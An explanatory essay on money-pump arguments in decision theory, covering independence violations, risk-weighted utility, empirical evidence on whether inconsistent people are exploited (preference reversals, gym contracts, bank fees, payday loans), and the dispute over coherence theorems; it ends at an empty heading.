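The new description makes Ellen consistent, but she still loses money. Suppose she has ticket D and the trader will offer her £1,000 for it if the ball isn't red. If she plans to refuse, getting nothing becomes a bitter disappointment after all, and D is worth only £198 to her. If she plans to accept, she effectively has C, worth £200. Without the trader, D was worth £228, so she will pay him £1 to stay away. The trader's offer has made what she already had worse, as the offer of a mountaineering trip did for Maurice. Her £1 buys her a real benefit, though a critic could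 fairly ask why she needed to buy it.

Fine enough descriptions of outcomes can excuse anybody, which is a familiar problem, but they also create a problem for measuring utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a person's utilities by asking how she ranks lotteries between outcomes. To measure the mother's, we would have to ask about a lottery between "Abby gets the treat and chance played no part" and "Ben gets the treat and chance played no part", which is impossible because chance would have played a part. Schwarz concludes that if outcomes can include anything people care about, we lose both a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximizing it. So the mother can be an expected utility maximizer, but we can no longer use the axioms about lotteries to show that she ought to be one.

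### Paying to keep the plan

If Ellen looks ahead, the trader can't charge her twice. She knows she would swap D back for C after the announcement, so she never buys D. But *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a scheme that works on people with foresight. Ellen starts with ticket D, and the trader tells her that unless she pays him £1 now, he will offer her £1,000 for the ticket if the ball isn't red. She knows she would accept, which would turn D into C. She prefers D, even with £1 less, so she pays. She could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both to pay and to sell.

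She would also pay to avoid free information. If nobody tells her whether the ball is red before the full result is announced, swapping D for C means trading a 19% chance of £1,200 for a 20% chance of £1,000, which she doesn't want to do. Critics treat paying to avoid information as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson think that begs the question, at least when people care about chances for their own sake. A mother who wants a fair toss should also avoid learning how the coin landed before deciding which child gets heads, because once she knows, she can't use the coin to be fair.

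*Money-Pump Arguments* includes a pump that relies only on the two preferences Ellen started with, so the trader doesn't need to guess what she would do after the announcement. She gets ticket C if a coin lands heads and ticket B if it lands tails. The trader will then offer to swap C for D, or B for A, for £2, and she would accept either offer.

| Prize | Overall chance with C on heads, B on tails | Overall chance with D on heads, A on tails |
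|---|---|---|
| £1,200 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| £1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| £0 | 40.5% | 40.5% |

Before the toss, her chances of each prize are the same with or without the swaps, so the trader would charge her £2 for nothing. If she foresees this, she pays him £1 at the start to leave her alone. The only further assumption is that she prefers more money to less when the odds are the same, which a cautious person can accept as easily as anyone.

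The mother can protect her plan in a similar way by paying a babysitter to toss the coin and hand over the treat. This keeps the toss fair, but she has to pay because she doesn't trust herself to stick to her plan.

### "You had your chance"

The mother in the story tells Ben no instead of hiring a babysitter, and Machina thinks she is entitled to refuse. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains his view that a person's later preferences should take account of the risks she has already borne. Ben bore a risk and lost. The mother's preferences cover the whole plan, including the half in which Ben would have won, and that half still matters even though it didn't happen.

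*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) also reports Machina's objection to the pump, which is that his critics tacitly assume a version of the principle that people like Ellen reject. Ellen denies that her choice between two tickets should ignore what they pay on red. The critics assume that once the ball turns out not to be red, her choice should ignore what would have happened if it had been. This assumption is called decision-tree separability, and someone who rejects independence has little reason to grant it. Gustafsson defends it separately, but his defense depends on the claim that it is irrational to care about plans and lost opportunities for their own sake.

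Machina's reply is more convincing for the mother, who at least has Ben and Abby to consider, than for Ellen. If Ellen sticks to her plan, she turns down a certain £1,000 and gambles on the £1,200 because the ball might have been red, though it wasn't. It is hard to say whom this benefits.

Bradley and Stefánsson test the mother's position with a harder case, in which tossing a coin costs money. An aunt can give £100 to Robbie, or toss a coin to decide whether Bobbie or Gina gets £99. She cares about all three equally. She would rather give Robbie £100 than give either of the others £99, but she prefers the toss to either of these because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, it seems she should give Robbie the £100, because the toss can no longer make things fairer. If she foresees this, she might as well give him the money at the start.

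They think this is too pessimistic, since people often settle things by tossing coins. On their view, having a chance is good for a person in itself, even if she loses. If the aunt backed out after the toss, she would destroy the benefit she had given Bobbie and Gina. This is true even if Gina has lost the toss and may seem to have no benefit left to destroy, because she had a real chance only if the aunt would have honored the result. An aunt who always backs out therefore never gives anyone a chance.

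Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend every violation of independence this way. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or green" to "red or green", because they like to know their chances. Suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't green. The bettor then no longer knows her chances on red either. Bradley and Stefánsson see no lasting benefit in sticking to a plan here, because she would have to ignore what she has learned. They question the assumption that she must rank a bet with an announcement partway through the same way as a bet without one. Ellen seems closer to this bettor than to the mother.

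Many real people would also side with Ben. Andreoni and colleagues ran experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego, who divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. A computer had already assigned ten of the 20 tickets, and the participant assigned the other ten. The family with the winning ticket got $10. If the computer gave one family eight tickets and the other two, participants mostly gave two to the first and eight to the second, so that each family had ten. In some rounds, the experimenters later announced that the winning ticket was one of the participant's own ten and let her reassign them. The most common response was to switch to five each.

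If the computer has given one family all ten of its tickets, this change raises that family's overall chance to 75%, as a second toss would raise Ben's. A participant who had wanted equal chances all along, like Machina's mother, would not have changed her tickets.

To find out whether these people were failing to keep to a plan or following a different idea of fairness, the researchers let some participants commit in advance. About 40% preferred to commit and about 30% preferred to stay flexible, but the people most likely to switch were overrepresented among those who wanted flexibility. Some of those who chose commitment may just have wanted to avoid answering twice. When participants had to write down instructions before the draw, many asked for equal chances at the start and an even split of their own tickets if one of them won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most often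 follow a simple rule of treating the families equally in whatever situation they face. They are consistent by that rule, although it gives one family better odds than the other.

### Squaring the odds

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the fullest theory on which preferences like Ellen's are rational. Briggs (2015), reviewing her book *Risk and Rationality*, explains that she offers it as a rival account of ideal rationality and not just as a description of how people choose. She still counts expected utility maximizers as rational, as Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, but she thinks other people can be rational too.

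In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, people differ in how much weight they give to a chance of doing better, as well as in their beliefs and desires. List the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The value of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, p₃ is the chance of getting x₃ or better, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. She starts with the worst she could get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's value.

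Suppose Frank is cautious in this way and values money at face value. Ticket B guarantees him nothing. It gives him a 99% chance of at least £1,000, which adds 0.9801 × £1,000, and a 19% chance of another £200, which adds 0.0361 × £200. B is therefore worth about £987 to him.

| Ticket | Average payout | Value to Frank |
|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £1,028 | £987 |
| C | £200 | £40 |
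| D | £228 | £43 |

So Frank makes Allais's choices without any regret or disappointment in the outcomes. He just gives more weight to how badly things could go.

The trader can also exploit him. After hearing that the ball isn't red, he values a 95% chance of £1,200 at 0.9025 × £1,200, or £1,083, which is more than £1,000. If he has ticket B, he will pay £5 to swap it for A before the draw and, if the ball isn't red, another £5 to swap back.

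Buchak replies that people like Frank can be rational over time as either sophisticated or resolute choosers. Briggs disputes that sophisticated choice can show that Frank is rational, and it does leave him in the same position as Ellen, paying the trader to stay away or paying not to hear about the ball.

If Frank is resolute, he faces a different objection, from Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*. If rational people choose between whole courses of action, they should consider all their lifetime gambles together, and Buchak's theory then recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. Suppose Frank can toss a coin to win £280 or lose £120. He values one toss at −£120 + ¼ × £400, or −£20, so he declines. But he values a hundred tosses together at about £6,900, not far below their average payout of £8,000, because the good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If he is resolute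 and expects to be offered a hundred tosses, he should therefore accept every one. If he instead considers his gambles one at a time, or in whatever groups they come in, his caution depends on the grouping. Thoma thinks it is then hard to say that the theory describes a steady attitude to risk.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) suggests a way to defend Frank, which depends on whether his attitude to risk is one of his ends or only a way of getting good outcomes. If he values safety for its own sake, his losses to the trader don't show that he is irrational, because money isn't all he wanted. He can sincerely claim this only if he would still want the safer ticket after seeing what it costs him over many draws.

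### Atlanta or Boston

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends violating independence for the sake of fairness when outcomes are uncertain. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because he feels more strongly, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job he badly wants in California, which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go there if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because Bob was so likely to get his way.

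The utilities below are invented, but they fit the story.

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 |
| Boston | 3 | 7 |
| California | 3 | 12 |

One fair-minded rule is to multiply Alice's expected utility by Bob's and choose the plan with the highest product, so that neither partner does too badly. With no job in prospect, Boston scores 3 × 7 = 21 and Atlanta scores 5 × 2 = 10. With an 80% chance of California, the fallback matters only 20% of the time:

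| If Bob doesn't get the job | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3.4 | 10 | 34 |
| Boston | 3 | 11 | 33 |

So the chance of California reverses their ranking of Atlanta and Boston, which independence forbids.

Suppose they have already arranged to move to Boston if the job falls through. An agent charges $100 to change the arrangement to Atlanta, and they pay because Atlanta wins by 34 to 33. Then the job falls through. If they now compare the two cities without considering California, Boston wins by 21 to 10, and they pay the agent another $100 to change it back. They have then spent $200 from their joint account on a move to Boston that was already arranged, and Alice and Bob would both rather have the money.

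Garrabrant's couple turn down the agent's offer to switch them back to Boston for a penny, because they are happy to move to Atlanta. Bob's wishes counted for a lot in the more likely case, so he can give way in this one. The couple know the job has fallen through, but they still follow the plan that was best before they knew. Garrabrant calls this being updateless.

An updateless couple can follow a plan they never made but would have made, whereas a resolute chooser sticks to a plan she actually made. In another version, Bob gets the job, and he and Alice decide on California without discussing anywhere else. Then the employer loses its funding overnight and withdraws the offer. Alice and Bob ask what they would have agreed on if they had considered this beforehand, and move to Atlanta.

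This is harder to apply, because Alice and Bob have to decide how far back to go. The day before Bob applied, his chances of getting the job may have looked like 10%, which by the same rule would make Boston the fair fallback. When they married, neither of them had heard of the job. If they can choose the date after seeing how things turned out, Alice can pick one that favors Atlanta and Bob one that favors Boston.

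Once they have settled on a starting point, their plan has the highest product, so no other plan could have given both of them a higher expected utility. If they could find a compromise that both preferred to Atlanta for the case where the job falls through, such as living in Boston with long summers in Atlanta, the rule would choose it.

Bob does lose something, though. By agreeing to Atlanta as the fallback, he gave up one unit of expected utility so that Alice could gain 0.4. Now that the job has fallen through, he has a life worth 2 to him when he could have had one worth 7, and California, which was meant to make up for this, is no longer possible. Alice can tell him that he had his chance. Whether that satisfies him depends on whether he still thinks the odds were a fair reason to give way, and the trader cannot make him pay for thinking so.

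## Whether people are exploited in practice

The department head, Mr. Whippee and the man who sold Nora her vouchers are all fictional. If inconsistent people are as easy to exploit as these stories suggest, real traders should have found them by now, and their losses should be observable. Experimenters have tested this by acting as the trader in laboratories, and economists have looked for the losses in supermarkets, gyms and banks.

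### Liking one bet and pricing the other

The easiest inconsistency to produce is the preference reversal. Many people who choose the safer of two bets will put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found this pattern in experiments and remarked that one "need not call this behavior irrational". They then took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and people played with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, list the bets they used. This is one pair:

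| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 10/12 | 9 chips | 3 chips | 7 chips |
| Riskier | 3/12 | 91 chips | 21 chips | 7 chips |

Players first chose between the bets in each pair and played the ones they chose. Later the dealer gave them the same bets one at a time and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one back. He then drew a random counteroffer. If it was at least as high as the player's price, he bought the bet for that amount, and otherwise the player had to play it. Under these rules, players gain nothing by exaggerating their prices. If the counteroffer is 9 chips, for example, someone who values a bet at 7 but asks for 10 misses the chance to sell it for 9.

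The results come from 53 complete games by 44 people. Among bets with a positive average payoff, players chose the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, occurring in 25 of 255 cases.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, but don't adjust far enough. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. Gamblers might also have asked high prices just because they wanted to play, so the game included bets that lost money on average. If people price these bets by starting from the possible loss, the riskier one should look worse to them than it is. When players chose the riskier of two bad bets, they later priced it as the worse one 76% of the time. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the analysis leaves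 out 182 of the 530 pairs of prices for bad bets, mostly pairs in which a player priced one bet as if it were a good one.

Economists were skeptical. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, say they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work, but their subjects also reversed their preferences with real money at stake. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, later reexamined existing data and concluded that stable preferences plus random mistakes can explain people's behavior when the payments give them a reason to answer truthfully.

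### Three trades

A trader can make money from a preference reversal. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, imagine a woman who prices a riskier bet at $5 and a safer one at $3, but prefers the safer one when she has to choose. The trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and then buys the safer one back for $3. She now has no bets and is $2 poorer.

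But she named those prices as a seller, and people usually ask much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The trader needs her to pay $5 for the riskier bet, so a real trader might never complete the first step.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made subjects whose choices conflicted with their stated prices go through the whole cycle of trades and lose money. According to Arkes and colleagues' review, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 in groups that faced at most two such trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit.

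Unsurprisingly, people stop giving answers that cost them money. The woman could stop quoting $5 without changing her tastes. But the lesson also carried over to new pairs of bets. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren (2003) found that it even carried over to hypothetical gambles in which the prize was something like seeing a grizzly bear, and nobody could trade against the subjects. In their experiment, a third of the answers were reversals at first, half that after three rounds, and under 5% after the ninth. People mostly changed by lowering their price for the riskier bet, which fits the idea that the price was the mistake. But a follow-up by Cherry and Shogren found that such subjects also lowered their prices for long shots they came across separately, so they may have just become wary of long shots.

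Trading in ordinary markets may not have the same effect. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had people trade bets repeatedly with no one exploiting their inconsistencies. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but the reversals persisted. James Cox and David Grether had earlier found that reversals declined over five rounds of auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that some of this decline came from sellers copying the market price. That price was lower than the typical seller's asking price, so sellers who copied it would ask for less, especially for the riskier bet, whose value is harder to judge.

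Most people encounter an overt money pump only in a confidence trick. A rule such as ignoring offers from strangers at the door probably protects them, and someone with very inconsistent preferences can follow it as well as anyone.

### Soup, beans and gym memberships

Outside the laboratory, the trader is usually hypothetical. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011) used supermarket records to calculate how much a trader could have extracted from shoppers, given what they bought and the prices they faced. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example that shows how such a calculation works. Here it is with tins of soup and beans:

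| Week | Price of soup | Price of beans | She buys | She pays | The other week's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 soup, 2 beans | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 soup, 1 beans | $5 | $4 |

Each week she buys the more expensive basket when she could have bought the cheaper one, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. A trader who knew her habits could sell her the basket she wants each week and buy the other week's basket. He would make $1 a week and end up with the same stock of tins he started with. She could have saved $2 over the two weeks by buying the baskets in the opposite order.

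Echenique, Lee and Shum average the profit over all the cycles of trades that a shopper's inconsistencies allow. Lanier and colleagues instead take the most a trader could make from her whole record of purchases. They prove that this maximum equals the least she could be overspending, whatever her tastes, if she wants the most total satisfaction for her money over the whole period.

This stricter standard flags some people who seem sensible. Suppose a man buys two tins at $2 each in the week he gets paid, and one tin at $1 the week after, when he has only a dollar left. He could have bought the same three tins for $4 instead of $5, so the standard counts a loss of $1. But he was short of cash, and his purchases don't reveal an inconsistent ranking, so Echenique, Lee and Shum's index would not count him.

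Neither measure shows why someone bought what she did. The woman may have had guests who liked beans in the first week, or she may share her kitchen with someone who does half the shopping. If her tastes were the same in both weeks, she wasted $2, but no trader took it from her.

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that many gym members pay more per visit than they would with day tickets. Suppose membership costs $60 a month and a day ticket costs $10. A woman who joins expecting to go eight times a month expects to save $20. If she goes only four times, she pays $15 a visit. Day tickets would give her the same four visits for $40, so her membership is a dominated strategy, assuming she cares only about exercise and money.

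She may have other reasons to join. Each extra visit is free once she has paid for the month, and that might be how she gets herself to go. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, report that DellaVigna and Malmendier argue forcefully that members are instead naive about how often they will feel like going. A later study by Mattia Nardotto supports this. People who had picked an overly expensive contract overestimated both how often they would go and how often they had already gone. Someone who uses her membership to motivate herself might be expected to keep better track of her visits. Experience did little to improve these people's choice of contract.

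So the gym member loses money because she overestimates how often she will go. Present bias helps explain why she stays home on a given evening, but if she anticipated it, she would buy day tickets or find a better way to make herself go.

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) looked for a more general cost by comparing how consistently people chose in an experiment with their household wealth. The more consistent people tended to be wealthier. We'd expect this if inconsistency steadily made people lose money, but also if patience with tedious questions helped people both in experiments and with their finances. Wealth might also make people more consistent, for instance by leaving them less distracted. A stronger test would be to teach some people to choose consistently and see whether they get richer.

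In 2011, however, Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems and found that those who violated time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than those who didn't. This held even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to risk, household income and success in school. But these were earnings in an experiment, so they don't cancel out the finding about wealth.

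### A search for victims

Arkes and colleagues reviewed the literature to find out whether inconsistency harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, none of which showed a person repeatedly losing money because her choices among three or more options formed a cycle. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, four tested whether reversals cost people anything. These were Chu and Chu's experiment, the two by Cherry and his co-authors, and one from 1985 in which trading against people reduced the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals less frequent. The reviewers then asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of harm. They received ten suggestions and thought only one of the new ones deserved a closer look.

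One possible reason for this is that accuracy matters more than consistency. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They found no correlation between how consistent a person's probability estimates were and how accurate they were, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

Arkes and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence of costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to measure, or looked for them, found none and failed to get published. The searches that the reviewers describe also covered only intransitive choices, preference reversals, the wording of options, and choices that change when someone adds another option, not preferences that change with time. The gym members and most of the borrowers whom economists worry about have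 preferences of this last kind.

### How rival traders protect Ruth

Present bias doesn't always cost people money. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. Their theorem covers any consumer whose overall satisfaction is a sum of separate amounts for each period, whatever she believes about her future behavior.

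This example adapts one from Laibson (2018), *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*. A woman called Ruth is due to get 3 kilos of rice today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Doubling the rice she eats on any day adds the same amount to that day's satisfaction. She gives every later day half the weight of the present one. She is naive, so she thinks that tomorrow she will want to divide what's left equally between the two remaining days.

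| Stage | Ruth's rice with a single trader | Ruth's rice with competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Today, Ruth wants to have equal amounts of rice on the last two days, and a trader with no rivals takes as much rice as she will give up for the exchange. Tomorrow she will want more of the remaining rice right away, and he will take some for that exchange too. She will end up with less rice on every day than she had at the start, and the trader will have a third of a kilo.

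Now suppose he has rivals. Any of them could offer Ruth slightly more rice than he does and still make a profit, and another could beat that offer. This continues until nobody makes a profit and she can swap rice between days kilo for kilo. She still changes her mind tomorrow, but she swaps back to her original 3, 2 and 1 without losing any rice.

If Ruth were sophisticated, even the single trader couldn't take any of her rice, because she would know today that she was going to undo the trade tomorrow.

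The theorem doesn't cover Jones, since no utility function fits her preferences among ice creams. But if someone opened a stall next to Mr. Whippee's and offered the same swaps for a cent each, she would presumably lose cents instead of dollars.

### Where the protection fails

Competition drives the trader's profit to zero, but it can't remove the cost of trading. Suppose each of Ruth's trades uses up 0.1 kilos of rice in delivery. She would still make both trades and end up with 2.95, 1.90 and 0.95 kilos, which is less on every day. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the same work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trading is costly, losses like this are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behavior.

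Ruth can also be worse off without losing any rice. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 kilos over three days and can trade kilo for kilo. Today she moves to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and tomorrow to 3, 2 and 1. She still has six kilos, but Laibson shows that she is worse off by her own standards on all three days. Today she dislikes having so much less on the last day than on the first, tomorrow she has less to look forward to, and on the last day she has less to eat. This happens even if she is sophisticated. She could prevent it by signing a contract that fixed her rations, provided no other trader offered to help her undo it.

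Unexpected fees are a more familiar problem. Laibson explains this with a model of a bank, illustrated here with made-up numbers. An account costs any bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers pay $60 in extra fees they didn't foresee. The other half take steps to avoid the fees, and would pay $10 not to have to. The bank collects an average of $30 in fees per customer, so competition pushes the price of an account down to $70.

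| Customer | Pays at this bank | Would pay at a bank with no extra fees |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the fees | $130 | $100 |
| Avoids the fees | $70, plus $10 worth of trouble | $100 |

The bank makes no profit. The naive customers pay $30 more than their accounts cost to run, and the money goes to the other customers.

An honest rival would not win over the naive customers by advertising a $100 account with no extra fees. Once those customers learn about their current bank's fees, they can stay there, avoid the fees, and be better off than at the rival. Educating customers costs their current bank money and gains the rival nothing, so neither bank has a reason to do it.

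Some of the evidence Laibson collects suggests that people are exploited in practice. In one survey, only 3% of people who had bought a printer said they had known what the ink would cost per page. In 80 eBay auctions, sellers received an average of $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when it was $3.99. Bidders apparently didn't lower their bids enough to make up for the charge. Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar found that credit card companies target less educated customers with offers that have low introductory rates but high fees for paying late or going over the limit.

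In the bank model, naive customers get some of the fees back through cheaper accounts. Heidhues and colleagues describe a case in which prices stop falling and firms keep profiting from naive customers, even with plenty of competition. If the up-front price falls far enough, it attracts people who don't want the product but take the offer for the money and avoid the fees. To keep these people away, firms stop cutting the price.

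Loans can be worse still, even if borrowers understand every term in the contract. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, a lender offers two ways to repay, one quick and cheap and the other slow and expensive. Naive borrowers sign up because they expect to repay quickly, but when the first payment comes due, they put it off and switch to the slow schedule. Lenders compete to make the quick schedule as attractive as possible, so these borrowers borrow too much and pay more than they planned. This happens even to borrowers who overestimate their self-control only slightly, because the lender sets the terms so that they will only just prefer to delay.

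### Why nobody runs the pump forever

A real trader like Mr. Whippee would struggle to make money from people with cyclic preferences. Lasting cycles seem to be uncommon, so he would have to find someone who has one, learn her preferences in detail, and keep rivals away. If she were like Chu and Chu's subjects, she would realize what was happening after about three trades.

A gym can exploit people more easily than a laboratory trader can, because the trader takes $2 within minutes and the victim sees it happen. The gym can sell everyone the same contract without knowing who will stay home. Members who stay home have little reason to suspect a trick, since the gym lets them in whenever they come. They lose the difference between what they paid and what day tickets would have cost for the visits they made, and a member who misremembers how often she went won't notice the loss.

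For this reason, the expensive inconsistencies mostly involve a mistaken forecast about oneself. Preference reversals can cost money too, but in the experiments they nearly vanished once people saw the loss. Nobody seems to have documented anyone being exploited through cycles like Jones's. People who overrate their own self-control are most at risk, and if Ru and Schoar are right, card companies target less educated people with their worst terms. Sophisticated customers with the same present bias can often avoid the fees, and naive customers sometimes pay for part of the sophisticated customers' bank accounts.

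Payday loans may be the closest real example of a money pump that works repeatedly. A borrower who can't repay on payday can often pay a fee to put off the debt, and two weeks later she owes the same sum and faces the same choice. The fee does buy her another two weeks with the money. But Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman found that most payday borrowers eventually default, and only after paying a great deal to keep the loan going. Someone who knew she was going to default would save those fees by defaulting sooner. In Skiba and Tobacman's calculations, only borrowers who were partly naive about their own impatience would wait so long.

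## What the coherence theorems prove

Researchers haven't documented anyone losing money the way Jones does, but they wouldn't need to if it were a mathematical fact that people who break the axioms lose something they want. Yudkowsky comes close to claiming this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he presents the pizza customer's loss as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". As he describes them, each theorem shows that anyone who avoids defeating herself in some particular way will look consistent in some particular way. He thinks someone who avoids all of these failings will act as if she were multiplying utilities by probabilities.

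One of his examples is Robert, who runs a hospital with a $100 million budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. No single price per life fits both decisions, and he could save more lives by moving money from the transplant to the machine. When no reallocation would save more lives, his spending fits a single price per life, apart from complications with projects too big for the remaining budget.

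Yudkowsky makes the same point about someone who values several things. A woman starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another for three. She ends up with five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples, whatever she thinks an orange is worth.

These results connect inconsistency with waste without assuming a trader who is out to exploit anyone. But they are modest, because the woman could have no opinion about whether six apples are better than two oranges and still make only consistent trades.

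In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, denied that any theorem supports the stronger claim, that someone whose preferences don't fit expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He checked the results people cite for it and found that none has this conclusion.

### The results people cite

| Theorem | Starting point | Conclusion | Gap |
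|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known odds | They fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | No mention of losses |
| Savage | Preferences over gambles without known odds, satisfying a similar list of axioms | They fit expected utility, with probabilities that come from the preferences themselves | No mention of losses |
| Dutch book | Someone who bets at the prices her credences imply | A bookmaker can guarantee her a loss if and only if her credences break the laws of probability | No limits on what she prefers |
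| Complete class | A utility for each action in each possible circumstance | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | No reason to have the utilities in the first place |

Of the first three theorems, only the Dutch book theorem involves a loss, and only for people whose credences violate the probability axioms. The pizza customer's credences could satisfy those axioms even though his preferences among toppings are cyclic.

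The complete class theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs. Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, after hearing a forecast that is right 80% of the time whatever the weather. On a rainy day, her utility is 6 with the umbrella and 0 without it. On a dry day, it is 8 with the umbrella and 10 without. She has four possible policies:

| Policy | Average utility if it rains | Average utility if it's dry | Best if the chance of rain is |
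|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 6 | 8 | Above 57% |
| Follow the forecast | 4.8 | 9.6 | Between 8% and 57% |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 | Below 8% |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 1.2 | 8.4 | Never |

Doing the opposite of the forecast is worse than following it whether or not it rains, so no probability of rain would make it the best policy. Each of the other policies is undominated and is best for some probability of rain. So if the woman avoids dominated policies, she acts as if she had assigned a probability to rain, even if she has never thought about one.

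That result is remarkable, but as Thornley points out, the theorem applies only to people whose preferences are already complete and transitive. It starts from the 6s and 8s in the table, and a woman who couldn't say whether she would rather stay dry and carry an umbrella or get wet and have her hands free would have no such numbers.

Thornley traces the stronger claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. On Thornley's reading, Omohundro left out completeness and so mistook acyclic preferences for transitive ones. For choices involving risk, Omohundro relied on an argument by Green, who had assumed all the axioms except independence and claimed to give independence only qualified support.

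### The egg and the wedding album

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which a person has no preference between two options and may still have none after one is slightly improved. In Thornley's example, someone torn between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when the egg comes with a dollar.

Many theorists think people have such gaps and are entitled to them. Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman's 2023 paper *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). As evidence of gaps, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) puts more weight on systematic changes in people's answers when a question is presented differently than on changes from one occasion to the next, because the latter might be random error around a complete ranking.

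Incomplete preferences might also explain some preference reversals. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Eliaz and Ok argued that these reversals are consistent with rational choice when preferences are incomplete. A gambler who can't compare a safer bet with a riskier one doesn't contradict herself by choosing the safer bet and putting a higher price on the riskier one.

It is hard to tell from one person's choices whether she has a gap in her preferences, but Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that it is sometimes possible to detect gaps in a whole population. They give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that two options can be impossible to compare. Given a suitable outside variable, they can then reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, using data on how many people chose each option.

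In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps. Suppose Iris has the egg and a dollar. She prefers having both to having the egg alone, but can't compare either option with the album. A dealer who has found the album offers it to her for the egg and the dollar. She has no preference, so she might accept. He then offers her the egg for the album, and she might accept again. She would then be back to having the egg, but without her dollar.

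Unlike Jones, Iris could refuse either trade without acting against her preferences. She can protect herself completely by never taking an option that is worse than one she has turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she can't take the egg alone, so she keeps the album.

Thornley shows that the rule never makes Iris act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z but the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than X, and would have taken X.

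### Yudkowsky's reply

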